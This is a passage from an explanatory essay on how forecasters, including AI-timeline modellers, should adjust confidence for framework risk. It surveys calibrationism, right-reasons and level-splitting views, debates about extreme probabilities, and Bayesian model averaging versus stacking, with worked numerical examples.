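P(reliable) is the chance that *x* matches the objective probability, and P(off) is the chance that it does not. The value *f* is the average of the probabilities H might have if *x* is off. Suppose half of pilots at this height get hypoxia, and an affected pilot's answer could be wrong by any amount, so *f* is 0.5. A pilot who was 99% sure of her fuel should then lower her confidence to 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 74.5%. One who started at 70% would drop only to 60%, and one who started at 50% would stay there. If the chance of being off were 70%, the pilot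 who started at 99% would drop to about 65%.

This is the two-case formula again, with *x* as the model output and P(off) as the framework risk. Elga's pilot ends at 50% because half of the answers are wrong. Roush's pilot ends at 74.5% because only half of pilots are impaired, and some of those will have enough fuel anyway. In the earlier timeline example, a fallback of 0.5 would give 71% instead of 65%. A forecaster who would have said 30% without the model has no reason to use 0.5, and Roush notes that *f* is where one includes whatever one knows about the likely direction of error.

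*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* makes the role of the starting point explicit by treating a person's reasoning as an instrument that reads "yes" or "no". If *p* is the probability of "yes" before the reading, and the instrument reads correctly with probability *r* whichever answer is true, then after a "yes" the probability should be

*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]

If an instrument does no better than chance, *r* is 0.5 and the formula gives back *p*. Someone who was 80% confident before the reading should still be 80% confident after it. The pilot ends up at 50% only if she was 50% confident before she looked at the gauges.

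For the same reason, it is risky to adopt a framework's overall accuracy as one's credence. Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, argues that calibrationism commits the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is. Suppose a framework answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, and the forecaster gave the milestone a 30% chance before consulting it. In 100 such cases, the milestone would arrive in 30, and the framework would predict it in 21 of these. It would also wrongly predict it in 21 of the other 70. A "yes" from the framework is therefore right only half the time, so the forecaster should say 50%, not 70%.

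Calibrationists can avoid the fallacy by using the right hit rate. Sliwa and Horowitz point out that once someone has seen an instrument's answer, the relevant rate is how often the instrument is right when it gives that answer. In the example this is 50%, which agrees with the formula. Roush's curve also avoids the fallacy, because it gives the probability of a particular claim and so depends on how likely that claim was to begin with.

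### Strong evidence and weak evidence

Calibrationism seems to leave out how strong the evidence is, an objection Sliwa and Horowitz raise against their own view. If Anton's expected reliability is 60%, then under calibrationism he should be 60% confident in dose B whether his medical evidence, properly assessed, supports it to degree 0.7, 0.8 or 0.99. Two forecasters whose frameworks are right 70% of the time would both report 70%, even if one had overwhelming data and the other had data that barely favoured the same conclusion. But strong evidence surely ought to count for more than weak evidence, even for someone who doubts their own judgement.

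A related complaint is that the view excuses bad reasoning. Anton's colleague Anna looks at the same evidence, wrongly concludes that dose A is right, and hears the same story about mushrooms. If only reliability counts, her 60% confidence in A is as rational as Anton's 60% confidence in B. Schoenfield describes someone with an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins who sees a coin land heads 100 times and decides that tails must be next. A rule that matches confidence to track record would count this belief as rational.

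Sliwa and Horowitz answer the complaint about Anna with a rule called Evidential Calibration. It says that a person's confidence in the conclusion the evidence really favours should equal their expected reliability, whatever they concluded. Anton and Anna should both be 60% confident in B, so Anna has made a mistake. Schoenfield doubts that there is any reason to accept this version. Someone who judges that there is enough fuel, and expects to be right 60% of the time, would have to be 60% confident that there is not enough whenever the evidence points that way. It is also hard to see how Anna could follow the rule, since she thinks the evidence favours A. Evidential Calibration may describe an ideal reasoner correctly, but a forecaster cannot use it to find out that their own model has misread the data.

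Sliwa and Horowitz mostly defend the view that the strength of evidence should not count separately from expected reliability. The evidence for a mathematical theorem is as strong as evidence can be, yet someone who has just worked through a long proof while exhausted should be no surer of it than of their other conclusions. They also cite Katia Vavova's point that people expect to assess clear evidence well, so a sign that they have made a mistake is surprising and should move them more than it would with messy evidence, where they already expected mistakes. Stronger evidence still tends to produce higher confidence, because people can usually expect to be more reliable when assessing it.

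This is a good reply if the hit rate comes from cases with equally strong evidence. If comparable frameworks are right 60% of the time even when their evidence looks overwhelming, then how strong the evidence looks is a poor guide to whether a framework is right. But a forecaster usually has a hit rate for a broad class that mixes strong cases with weak ones. Applying that rate to every case ignores differences in the strength of their evidence, so the objection still matters in practice even if calibrationists can answer it in principle.

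Christensen's version, the Idealized Thermometer Model, uses the strength of the evidence directly. It starts from the credence that the first-order evidence would support if there were no doubts about the person's reliability. The final credence is how likely the conclusion is, given that someone with this person's record and impairments arrived at that starting credence. Starting credences of 99% and 70% can therefore lead to different final credences, just as readings of 35 and 20 degrees on a faulty thermometer can support different estimates of the temperature.

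Steel (2015) accepts the result that critics find absurd, arguing that people should set their confidence by the higher-order evidence alone, whatever the first-order evidence supports.

Ye (2022), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, concedes that the traditional view faces serious difficulties and proposes a replacement, Evidence-Discounting Calibrationism. She argues that it is plausible in its own right and avoids those difficulties. As its name suggests, the new view gives first-order evidence less weight when one has reason to doubt one's reliability, whereas the traditional view leaves that evidence out.

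Different rules for discounting a forecast can give very different answers. Suppose evidence would move someone from even odds to 99 to 1, or 99%. One simple way to halve its weight is to take the square root of the odds, which leaves about 10 to 1, or 91%. Roush's rule, given an even chance that the forecaster is unreliable, reduces 99% to 74.5%. When the evidence supports only 70%, both methods give about 60%. The choice of rule therefore matters most for the forecasts that look best supported.

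### Unreliable or irrational

Dorst distinguishes evidence that one's opinions are unreliable from evidence that they are irrational. The two usually go together, because reasoning well tends to lead to the truth. But a student who trusts a textbook full of fabrications has unreliable opinions, even though trusting a textbook was rational. Someone who believes every prediction in an apparent crackpot's email is irrational, even if the crackpot turns out to see the future. Ye adds the case of a doctor who takes a drug that makes them overlook symptoms. The doctor reasons properly from the symptoms they notice but will still tend to misdiagnose patients.

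Framework risk is a matter of reliability, because a framework can be inadequate even when no one has reasoned badly. Lord Kelvin could hardly have allowed for radioactive decay before its discovery, whereas someone could have caught the unit mix-up that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter. Both errors count as framework risk, but only the mix-up involved a failure to use the available information properly.

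The distinction affects what can resolve the doubt. The pilot could land, breathe normally and redo the calculation correctly from the evidence she already had. Kelvin could not have found his error by rechecking his arithmetic. A forecaster who has carefully reviewed a timeline model's code and reasoning has therefore reduced one part of the framework risk, but the chance that the model is missing a mechanism is about the same as before. The forecaster can also admit to a large framework risk without believing that their own forecast is irrational, because they can think that the model is the best reading of the available evidence and that the best reading will quite often be wrong.

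Some calibrationists prefer reliability for a more general reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with a clock that has a minute hand but no markings. Chloe sees the hand at 20 minutes past. Her eyesight isn't perfect, so she should be most confident in 20 and a little less confident in 19 and 21. If the hand is really at 19 or 21, her credence in 20 is too high, and it is never too low. If she lowered it to the average of the credences that might be rational, it would no longer match what her view of the clock supports. A principle that ties confidence to reliability doesn't have this problem.

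### What a forecaster needs to apply the view

A calibrationist forecaster needs a reference class, meaning a set of comparable frameworks already applied to questions whose answers are now known, and a hit rate for that class. The hit rate should cover only cases where the frameworks gave a similar answer with similar confidence. The forecaster has to decide what makes a framework comparable before looking at how each class would change the forecast. A timeline model is an extrapolation of exponential trends, a simulation of economic inputs and a forecast about AI, and each of these classes could have a different hit rate.

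A forecaster who can't choose between classes can average their hit rates to get an expected reliability. If one class has a hit rate of 70% and another 40%, and both seem equally apt, the expected reliability is 55%. A later section covers the hit rates researchers have measured.

If 80% ranges like Daniel Kokotajlo's for the Automated Coder contained the outcome only half the time, a calibrationist would give his range 50%. The hit rate doesn't show how to divide the other 50% between dates before the range and dates after it. To divide it, the forecaster needs to know which way past frameworks missed, or has to fall back on a view formed without the model.

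Calibrationists disagree about what to do when no comparable frameworks exist. Elga argues that in some cases the question of how reliable one is has no answer. For example, someone who sets aside all their moral beliefs has too little left to judge whether those beliefs are reliable. A forecaster who sets aside everything they have inferred from compute trends and AI benchmarks may be in a similar position, although they still know something about how technological forecasts tend to turn out.

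Sliwa and Horowitz hold that people may trust their reasoning until they have evidence against it. If people had to establish their reliability first, they could never start, because checking a track record also takes reasoning. Sliwa and Horowitz admit that their view treats someone with no evidence about their reliability like someone with plenty of evidence of perfect reliability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen and Vavova similarly hold that people should revise their beliefs only insofar as they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken.

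Timeline forecasters can't rely much on a default of trust, because they have reasons for doubt. Their models are new, capable people disagree with them by decades, and the AI Futures Project has already seen a speed-up to which the most aggressive version of its model gave a very low probability. These reasons don't give forecasters a precise expected reliability. Schoenfield notes that this is normal, and that calibrationism would miss many of the cases it was meant for if it applied only to people who have one. Roush's formula still works with rough guesses for the chance of being off and for what to believe in that case. But the forecaster then chooses a framework risk and a fallback by judgement, as Ord and colleagues did for the particle colliders, without a hit rate to check those choices against.

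## Keeping the conclusion until a specific fault is found

A forecaster with no hit rate has to guess the chance that the framework is wrong. Some philosophers and forecasters think this guess is unnecessary, because a general worry about error is no reason to change a conclusion that the evidence supports well. They would keep the model's 80% until someone finds a specific fault in the data, the equations or the code.

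The philosopher Sophie Horowitz devised a case that shows how the positions differ. Sam, a police detective, works through the night on a jewel theft and correctly concludes from the evidence that the thief is Lucy. His partner Alex then tells him that his late-night reasoning was sloppy nine times out of the last ten, and that he is usually wrong about what the evidence supports. Calibrationists would say Sam should lose most of his confidence. Defenders of the right-reasons view would say he should stay confident that Lucy did it and that his evidence shows it. Level-splitters would say he can stay confident that Lucy did it while accepting that his evidence probably doesn't show it.

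### The right-reasons view

Thomas Kelly defended the right-reasons view in 2005 with an argument about disagreement. Suppose two equally able forecasters study the same data on computing power and benchmarks, and one concludes that a milestone will arrive by 2035 while the other concludes that it won't. When they compare conclusions, each has the data plus two opposing opinions of equal weight. The opinions cancel, so whoever read the data correctly should keep their conclusion. Kelly later gave up this strict version and held that both the data and other people's opinions count.

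Opposing opinions cancel out only if they are equally strong. Sam has Alex's warning against his reasoning and nothing similar in its favour.

Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, reaches a similar conclusion without any cancelling. He starts from the Akratic Principle, which rules out holding an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it in one's current situation. Philosophers call this mismatch akrasia, a word they also use for acting against one's own judgement. Applied to Sam, the argument runs as follows:

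1. Suppose that rationality requires Sam to believe that Lucy is the thief. In Titelbaum's terms, every flawless combination of attitudes open to Sam then includes this belief.
2. Suppose that, after Alex's warning, rationality also permits Sam to think that he is forbidden to believe this. At least one flawless combination then includes that thought.
3. This combination has to include the required belief as well, so Sam would be akratic.
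4. Under the Akratic Principle no akratic combination is flawless, so the two suppositions can't both be true.

Titelbaum keeps the first supposition and drops the second. If the evidence requires Sam to believe that Lucy is the thief, he can't rationally believe that it requires something else. Titelbaum generalizes this into the Fixed Point Thesis, that mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality. So when two equally able people disagree, the one who judged the evidence correctly should "stick to her guns".

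A calibrationist can accept all four steps but reject the first supposition. Alex's warning added to Sam's evidence, so rationality may no longer require him to believe that Lucy is the thief. Titelbaum's answer depends on the further claim that everyone has a justification for true beliefs about what their situation requires, and that no empirical evidence can defeat that justification. Justin (2024), in *Higher-Order Evidence in Science*, calls commitments of this sort very strong. It is hard to accept that Sam has such a justification when he has been awake all night.

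Titelbaum supports the claim by comparing rationality with logic. Some Bayesian systems let a person doubt that if all humans are mortal then Socrates, a human, is mortal. In such a system, learning that Socrates is mortal may not count as evidence that all humans are. So a rule about how to reason can depend on people being certain of a particular truth. Titelbaum thinks requirements of rationality work similarly, so a supposed requirement isn't genuine if rationality permits people to disbelieve it.

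Even if Titelbaum is right, a forecaster gains little, because he restricts his thesis to truths that people can know without observation and sets aside mistakes about what one's evidence is. Whether certain data support an 80% forecast may be a truth of this kind, but most framework risk comes from empirical questions, such as whether AI capability will keep following effective compute.

### Level-splitting

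Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argued for level-splitting in 2014 by rejecting the alternatives, and Justin sets out her reasoning. It looks correct to follow the rule of believing what the evidence supports, and also the rule of giving up a belief when there is good reason to think it irrational, but Sam can't follow both. A master rule, which Lasonen-Aarnio calls an "über-rule", would solve this by giving the right response to every possible situation, including every warning. But if it existed, the ordinary rules would be wrong as general rules, and the master rule would be too tied to particular situations to guide anyone.

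Another solution is to rank the rules, with a higher rule for deciding which one to follow. But Sam could get evidence that he has misapplied the higher rule, perhaps because he is too tired to use it properly. He would then need a still higher rule, and so on forever, unless some rule were immune to doubt. An immune rule would have the same problems as the master rule.

The remaining alternative is that Sam faces a real dilemma and will be irrational whatever he does. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that this follows only if both rules belong to the same kind of assessment, and she thinks they don't. Sam can be rational to believe that Lucy is the thief and still deserve criticism for disregarding evidence about his own limitations. Grajner and Schmidt report in *Defending the Enkratic Requirement* that she calls such people "unreasonable" because they show dispositions that are bad for acquiring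 knowledge or true belief.

This concession matters more to forecasters than the theory does, because they want habits that produce accurate forecasts, and Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that ignoring evidence of one's own unreliability is a bad habit. A level-splitter may call the unadjusted 80% rational without objecting to someone adjusting it for accuracy.

Brian Weatherson similarly argues that what people should do can differ from what they should believe they should do. In an example that Titelbaum discusses, Frances correctly believes that she may lie to prevent a serious wrong. Her professors, brilliant followers of Kant, then give her stronger reasons to think that lying is wrong than she can give for her own view. Weatherson thinks that when a man with an axe asks where her flatmate is, Frances should lie and should also believe that lying is wrong.

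Titelbaum answers that whatever makes the professors worth believing, such as their long study of these cases and their record of being right, also makes their advice worth following. Likewise, if critics of a timeline model are credible enough to convince a forecaster that the evidence doesn't support 80%, they also give the forecaster reason to lower the forecast.

### Why "p, but my evidence does not support p" looks irrational

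If Sam follows the level-splitters, he will think "Lucy is the thief, but my evidence doesn't support that". He would have to consider himself lucky to have found the right person. His thought resembles "it's raining, but I don't believe it", which could be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. Philosophers call such sentences Moore-paradoxical, after G. E. Moore. Grajner and Schmidt think that Sam would be irrational, but they admit that the resemblance doesn't prove this, because the two halves of his thought don't contradict each other.

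Grajner and Schmidt also consider an argument from Alex Worsnip, who points out that people who notice they hold two such beliefs usually drop one. His example is a man who believes he is extremely attractive to the opposite sex and also that his evidence indicates he isn't. They agree that such a person is hard to make sense of, but doubt that this alone shows he is breaking a rule he ought to follow.

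Grajner and Schmidt argue that if Sam believes Lucy is the thief because of the evidence, and not as a blind guess, he also believes that the evidence supports her guilt, even if he never puts this into words. If Alex convinces him that it doesn't, and Sam still believes on that evidence that Lucy is the thief, he holds contradictory beliefs about the evidence. This argument works well against Sam, who is convinced that his evidence doesn't support his conclusion. It doesn't apply to someone who merely suspects that their evidence is weaker than it seems, and Grajner and Schmidt set degrees of confidence aside.

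### How some mismatch can be rational

Forecasters are usually in the milder position, which Dorst (2018) illustrates with his own case in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*. He is confident of the paper's thesis, that akrasia can be rational, because he thinks his arguments are good. But he was confident of his earlier theses for the same reason, and often found later that he had been overconfident. So he allows that he may be overconfident again.

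In Dorst's simplified model, the evidence warrants 70% confidence in the thesis. It also warrants 75% confidence that 70% is the right figure, and 25% confidence that the right figure is 60%. His average estimate of how confident he should be is therefore 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 60%, or 67.5%. It is rational for him to be 70% confident even though this is slightly higher than his own estimate.

An adjustment such as moving to 67.5% does not remove the mismatch in general, as Skipper explains in *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?* If people's confidence should always equal their average estimate of the rational level, then someone who learned exactly which levels of confidence were rational for them would adopt those levels. They would also be certain that those levels were the rational ones, so this certainty has to be part of what is rational. Under this rule, then, anyone who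 is unsure what they should believe is already not believing as they should.

So either rational people are always certain what they should believe, or their beliefs can differ a little from what they think they should believe. Dorst accepts the mismatch. Skipper explores the first option, on which someone who is certain that their belief is rational seems entitled to dismiss every warning as misleading. He thinks he can avoid this problem, though only with substantial assumptions about rationality and evidence. Dorst's option seems more natural for forecasters, who are often unsure what their data support. In *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022), Christensen also argues that akrasia is sometimes rational, and that typical cases are irrational for a deeper reason than the mismatch itself.

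Dorst's argument would allow a forecaster to report 70% while suspecting that 60% might be right, but his example doesn't justify staying at 80% while convinced that the evidence supports 30%.

He lists but does not defend a candidate rule that would limit how far doubt can lower a forecast. Under this rule, if a forecaster should be at least 90% sure that the evidence supports at least 80% confidence, they should be at least 72% confident (0.9 × 80%).

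### The million-statements test

Forecasters have had a similar argument without the philosophical terms. In *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to estimate the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world. One in a million seemed too high, because he would much rather run the collider than press a button with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. But he also thought he couldn't make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which suggests that one in a million was too low.

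A commenter pointed out that these judgements would lead Yudkowsky to make inconsistent choices. Faced with a million risks to humanity, each of which he gives a probability below one in a million, he would rather take any particular one than press the button, but would rather press the button than take one at random. Yudkowsky admitted the inconsistency and didn't know which way to resolve it.

*Advancing Certainty* (2010), a post by a writer who uses the name komponisto, rejects the test. Making a million statements at one every ten seconds would take months without sleep, and anyone would make mistakes from exhaustion. komponisto thinks the test is persuasive because people picture this, and argues that a probability should measure the strength of the evidence rather than a feeling of confidence. In the picture komponisto prefers, a person programs their model of the world into a computer,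 feeds in data from thousands of cases and counts the wrong answers.

A wrong answer would then show that the model was bad, and the remedy would be to find and fix the fault, as a programmer does, instead of promising to be more modest in future. komponisto also holds that the model has to include the probability that it is wrong. Anyone who thinks that one in a million is too low for the collider needs better reasons than those for the low figure, and a "vague sense of uneasiness" is not enough.

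To people who cite Lord Kelvin, komponisto replies that we now know where he went wrong and can avoid his mistakes, so past scientific predictions are the wrong comparison for present ones, or at least weaker evidence against them. This is fair for errors that people have already explained. But komponisto grants that nobody may have been able to spot the flaws at the time. This is a serious concession, because if Kelvin had kept his estimate until someone found a specific fault, he would have kept it until the discovery of radioactivity. Modern geologists can avoid his error because they know about radioactivity, but they could still be wrong because of something they have yet to discover.

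komponisto also tells readers that if they expect to change their minds later, they should do so now. This advice counts against waiting for a specific fault. Suppose a forecaster holds to a model's 80%, would drop to 30% on learning of a serious fault, and thinks there is a 30% chance that someone will find one. Today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later. For that average to be 80%, the forecast would have to rise to about 101% if nobody finds a fault, which is impossible. If it would simply stay at 80%, the right forecast today is 65%, the same as the two-case formula gave for these figures. The forecaster can resist this only by disputing the 30% chance of a fault, and komponisto would want a reason for whatever figure they chose.

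### Error-prone reasoners

One commenter on the post objected that standard probability theory assumes perfect reasoners, whereas people are "running on error-prone hardware", and suggested that people might need a different theory, perhaps with upper and lower bounds on probabilities. Another argued that someone who makes one mistake in 100,000 calculations should not assign any probability below one in 100,000. komponisto answered that a belief in a minimum level of uncertainty needs justifying like any other belief.

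A third reader thought that the mistakes were the justification. In experiments on hard questions, people consistently give ranges that are too narrow, and going by the raw results, answers they call 99% certain would be wrong about 40% of the time. Someone defending the post agreed that such results should move a physicist's probabilities somewhat, but argued that when physicists calculate an extremely small chance that a marble statue will wave its hand, no survey of human error should raise it to 1%.

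Both sides of that exchange are right. A record of mistakes can justify a discount, but the size of the discount also depends on the fallback. A rate of one mistake in 100,000 calculations implies a one-in-100,000 chance of the statue waving only if the statue were certain to wave whenever the calculation was mistaken.

Another commenter tried the test on the statement "I will not win the lottery". Anyone who doubts they could say this a million times without a mistake would seem to have reason to buy tickets, since a jackpot can be far more than a million times the ticket price. The commenter thought the test was at fault. There may not be a million unrelated subjects on which a person can be that confident, but people can reliably calculate the odds in plenty of broadly similar cases. AI timelines are not such a case, because forecasters cannot calculate the chance of a research breakthrough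 as they can the chance of winning a lottery.

In December 2010 komponisto and Scott Alexander continued the argument in an exchange headed *I've got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty*. komponisto objected to people who, out of a "general worry about human overconfidence", call one in ten billion too low a probability for God's existence. Some had made the same complaint about komponisto's estimate of a 0.001 chance that Amanda Knox, an American student whom an Italian court had convicted of murder, was guilty.

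Alexander doubted that komponisto could judge a thousand such trials and be wrong only once, even if a computer did the hard work to rule out fatigue. Alexander had just tested himself and missed 2 of the 10 questions on which he was 96% sure. Someone with accurate confidence would expect to miss fewer than one. Italy's highest court cleared Knox in 2015, but a single case can't show whether 0.001 was a better estimate than 0.1.

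A third participant suggested asking only about trials that a judge picks out as obvious. Many trials are contested, and nobody should expect to get nearly all of those right, but a careful judge might be able to pick out a thousand obvious trials and be wrong about only one. A forecaster would similarly have to show that they can tell sound frameworks from unsound ones before the outcome is known.

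### What these views imply for a research community

Justin tests the philosophical views on cases about scientists. In one, Max, a doctoral student in pharmacology, tests a new antibiotic late in the evening after a ten-hour shift and finds that it works no better than an existing one. The next day she reads that researchers in those conditions botch half of their experiments. She did everything correctly, but she has no way to check this.

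A defender of right reasons would tell Max to ignore the news, and a level-splitter would let her keep her conclusion while doubting that it was rational. If every laboratory worked like this, wrong results would stand until someone found a specific mistake, and a mistake such as mixing up two rows of dishes late at night might leave nothing to find.

Justin's main argument is about practices that most scientists accept. Max correctly believes that several studies indicate that a medicine has a certain side effect. She then reads a systematic review that rates all the existing studies as extremely low quality. In another case, she finds that a compound reduced bacterial growth by 20%, but a significance test gives a *p*-value of 0.2. If the compound did nothing, a difference at least this large would still appear about 20% of the time, and her field usually requires 5% or less.

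On Justin's account, the review and the test are higher-order evidence about how far to trust the studies and the data, and they add no evidence about the medicine or the compound. Right-reasons theorists would have to tell Max to ignore this evidence, and level-splitters would have to let her keep her beliefs unchanged. Both views would then imply that scientists who take reviews and *p*-values seriously are irrational.

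Justin considers the reply that Max's cases involve a more ordinary kind of doubt. Someone who sees a table that looks red and then learns that a red light is shining on it loses their reason for thinking the table is red, and no philosopher in this debate objects to their changing their mind. Justin answers that Max's evidence, unlike the sight of the table, still supports her original belief on balance.

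The reply seems stronger than Justin allows, at least for the significance test. A *p*-value comes from the same data as the 20% difference and helps show how much weight that difference deserves as evidence. A right-reasons theorist can say that Max misread her data until she calculated the *p*-value. One could also object that significance tests and systematic reviews are controversial, but Justin notes that most of their critics want scientists to use them more strictly, not abandon them.

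The review is a harder case for the right-reasons view. Reviewers often mark a study down for a feature such as the lack of a proper control group, without showing that the feature made its result wrong. Their stated reason is that studies with that feature have often misled people.

A forecaster who takes 15 points off a model's output also needs a stated reason. The difficulty of forecasting doesn't explain why the framework risk should be 0.3 and not 0.03, or what to believe if the framework is broken. The disagreement is over whether a base rate of failure among similar frameworks is a good enough reason. komponisto expects that rate to fall as people learn from each failure, while Alexander expects more of today's physical theories to be wrong than komponisto does.

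The record of past frameworks could settle this. If each generation of frameworks corrects the faults of the last and still fails about as often, forecasters have reason to be less confident in the current framework's conclusion, even if nobody can find a specific fault in it. If failures become rarer, forecasters should give the older failures less weight.

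## Averaging over rival models

A forecaster who can't tell which of several models is right can use Bayesian model averaging, which averages the models' forecasts, weighting each by the model's probability given the data. This extends the two-case formula, which has one model and a fallback, to several models.

*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) recommended averaging over models because analysts commonly search their data for the best-fitting model structure, then calculate as if they had known all along that it was right. The resulting ranges include uncertainty about the parameters but not about the structure, so they are often too narrow.

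Draper cites a simulation by Adams, who generated data in which the predictors were unrelated to the outcome and then tried 114 strategies for building a regression model. Because there was no real relationship, the *p*-values should have averaged 0.5. Every strategy that used one of two standard methods for choosing predictors produced an average below 0.01, which most researchers would take as strong evidence of a relationship.

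### How the weights work

The forecaster starts by giving each model a prior probability, P(M), before looking at the data. The next step is to work out how probable each model made the data. A model usually has parameters with uncertain values, written θ, so the forecaster averages over them:

P(data | M) = ∫ P(data | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ

A model's marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over the model's possible parameter values, weighted by their prior probabilities. Suppose a model allows a slow growth rate and a fast one, each with a prior probability of 0.5. If the data have a probability of 0.4 under slow growth and 0.02 under fast growth, the marginal likelihood is 0.21.

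Bayes' theorem then gives each model its posterior weight:

P(M | data) = P(data | M) P(M) / [the sum of P(data | M) P(M) over all the models]

Finally, the forecaster averages the models' predictions for the event X, using these weights:

P(X | data) = the sum of P(X | M, data) P(M | data) over all the models

If a rival model has a marginal likelihood of 0.07 and the two models have equal priors, the first model gets a weight of 75% and the rival gets 25%. If the first model gives an 80% chance of a milestone by 2035 and the rival gives 40%, the averaged forecast is 70%.

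The weights can depend heavily on choices that hardly affect the predictions. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes a parameter whose estimate will probably fall between −1 and 1. A normal prior with a scale of 10 is already almost flat over that range, and so is one with a scale of 100. But the wider prior spreads its probability over many values that fit badly, which cuts the model's posterior odds against any rival roughly tenfold. If the model had started at 50% against a single rival, it would fall to about 9%. A timeline modeller who widens a parameter's range out of caution could therefore end up with a model that gets much less weight than a less cautious modeller's, even if both make the same forecast.

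Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues reported in their widely used tutorial, *Bayesian model averaging* (1999), that averaging improved predictions of data the models had not seen. Draper, in a comment published with the tutorial, called the result of one of its medical examples "hardly a rousing victory". Among the patients whom averaging put in the high-risk group, 81% died, against 75% for a standard method that picks a single model. Each figure had a margin of error of five or six points. Draper expected the largest gains where there are few observations for each candidate predictor. Timeline forecasters have few observations, so they have a lot to gain from averaging but little data for setting the weights.

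### The price of oil in 1986

Averaging over models helps only with doubts that the chosen models represent. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast oil prices. They ran ten leading econometric models under twelve scenarios, each a set of assumptions about things like supply and economic growth. Their report focused on one "reference" scenario. Draper calculated that an equal-weight average of the ten models under that scenario gives about $39 a barrel for 1986, with a 90% range of $27 to $51, but the actual price was about $13.

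Draper then redid the forecast with information available in 1980. He spread weight over all twelve scenarios and allowed for each model's prediction error. The median stayed at $39, but the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile widened to $20–$92. About 40% of the variance came from differences between scenarios, 40% from differences between models and 20% from prediction error.

Draper said that $13 was unlikely under this forecast but "by no means out of the question", and that decision makers who used it would have hedged much more. He was right about the hedging, but the forecast's 1st percentile was $14, so the actual price still fell in its lowest 1%. He also chose the size of the prediction error himself, years after the event. A forecaster in 1980 who averaged over every available model and scenario would still have found the outcome very surprising.

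One remedy is to put more models on the list, but nobody can list them all. Draper considers ten observations that can each be 0 or 1. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and a model in the most general sense is any way of dividing probability among them. Describing one takes 1,023 numbers, too many for ten observations to determine. Each further observation doubles the number of sequences, so the space of possible models grows much faster than the data.

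Both Draper and Yao et al. see merit in building a larger model that contains the rival models as special cases, as the AI Futures Project did for exponential and faster-than-exponential growth. Such a model also covers only the failures someone has already thought of.

### When every model on the list is false

Statisticians distinguish three settings by how the truth relates to the list of models. In an M-closed setting, one of the models is true, though nobody knows which. In an M-complete setting, the true model is not on the list, but the analyst has a fuller model in mind and uses the listed ones because they are easier to calculate with or explain. In an M-open setting, the true model is not on the list and nobody can write it down. Timeline forecasting is M-open, because no forecaster can write down the true process by which AI research advances.

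Yao and colleagues explain that Bayesian model averaging suits the M-closed setting. In the other two settings, as data accumulate, the weights settle on the single model closest to the truth, meaning the one that gives the data the highest probability over the long run, even though that model is false.

This happens because likelihoods multiply. Suppose a statistician has two models of a fair coin, both wrong. One says that heads comes up 30% of the time and the other says 80%. For a head and a tail, the first model gives 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and the second gives 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, so the first is slightly better, by a factor of about 1.3 for every two flips. After 100 flips with 50 heads, that factor has compounded to about 800,000. A statistician who began with equal weights is now almost certain of the first model and predicts heads 30% of the time, and more flips strengthen that certainty.

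So a weight near 100% means only that a model beat its rivals on the list, not that it is adequate for the question in Ord and colleagues' sense.

### Stacking

Stacking is the main alternative. It drops the question of which model is true and looks for the combination of models that predicts best. In the version that Yao and colleagues recommend, the analyst removes one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability each model gives to the missing observation. After doing this for every observation, the analyst chooses the weights *w*, which can't be negative and must add up to one, to make this average as large as possible:

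(1/*n*) × the sum over observations *i* of log [ the sum over models of *w* × P(observation *i* | the other observations, M) ]

The logarithm is higher when a combination gave more probability to what happened, and very low when it gave almost none. In the coin example, the best weights are 60% on the first model and 40% on the second, because 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% is 50%. Stacking gets the right prediction here even though both models are wrong, and its weights become more accurate with more data.

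Based on simulations and real data, Yao and colleagues recommend stacking over Bayesian model averaging when the truth isn't on the list. The theoretical support for stacking is strongest for large samples, because the average score on the removed observations approaches the expected score on new ones as the number of observations grows. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) offers a Bayesian justification for this use of removed observations, though it is weaker in the M-open setting, where nobody has specified the distribution that the scores should converge to. Statisticians have still used stacking there with good results.

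Even so, stacking can't produce a forecast outside the range of its models' forecasts. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, stacking would put all its weight on the second model and predict 80%. Similarly, if every timeline model in a set gives at least a 95% chance of a milestone by 2040, so does every weighted average of them, including the one from Bayesian model averaging.

A more serious difficulty for timelines is that stacking has to be fitted to outcomes like the one it will predict, and there are few of these. Removing one benchmark score from the middle of a series tests whether a model can fill a gap. Forecasting the arrival of the Automated Coder requires knowing how well the models extrapolate years ahead, to a time when AI systems do much of the research themselves. Ten years of data contain at most two five-year forecasts that don't overlap. With so few outcomes, the weights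 that fit best depend mostly on luck. With a single outcome, stacking gives all the weight to whichever model made that outcome most probable.

### Models that agree on the data and disagree about the forecast

Draper's second example shows that the weights can leave a long extrapolation far from settled. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers and managers discussed whether cold would damage the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Forecasters expected 31°F for the launch, but no earlier shuttle had launched below 53°F. Failed O-rings destroyed Challenger shortly after takeoff.

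Draper took the records of the 23 earlier flights and six models of how often a joint's main O-ring would erode, and gave the models equal priors.

| Model of O-ring erosion | Weight after the data | Average probability of erosion at 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, first curve | 28% | 97% |
| Temperature, second curve | 29% | 90% |
| Temperature, third curve | 30% | 85% |
| Temperature and test pressure | 6% | 88% |
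| Temperature with a squared term | 6% | 54% |
| No effect of temperature | 0.5% | 5% |

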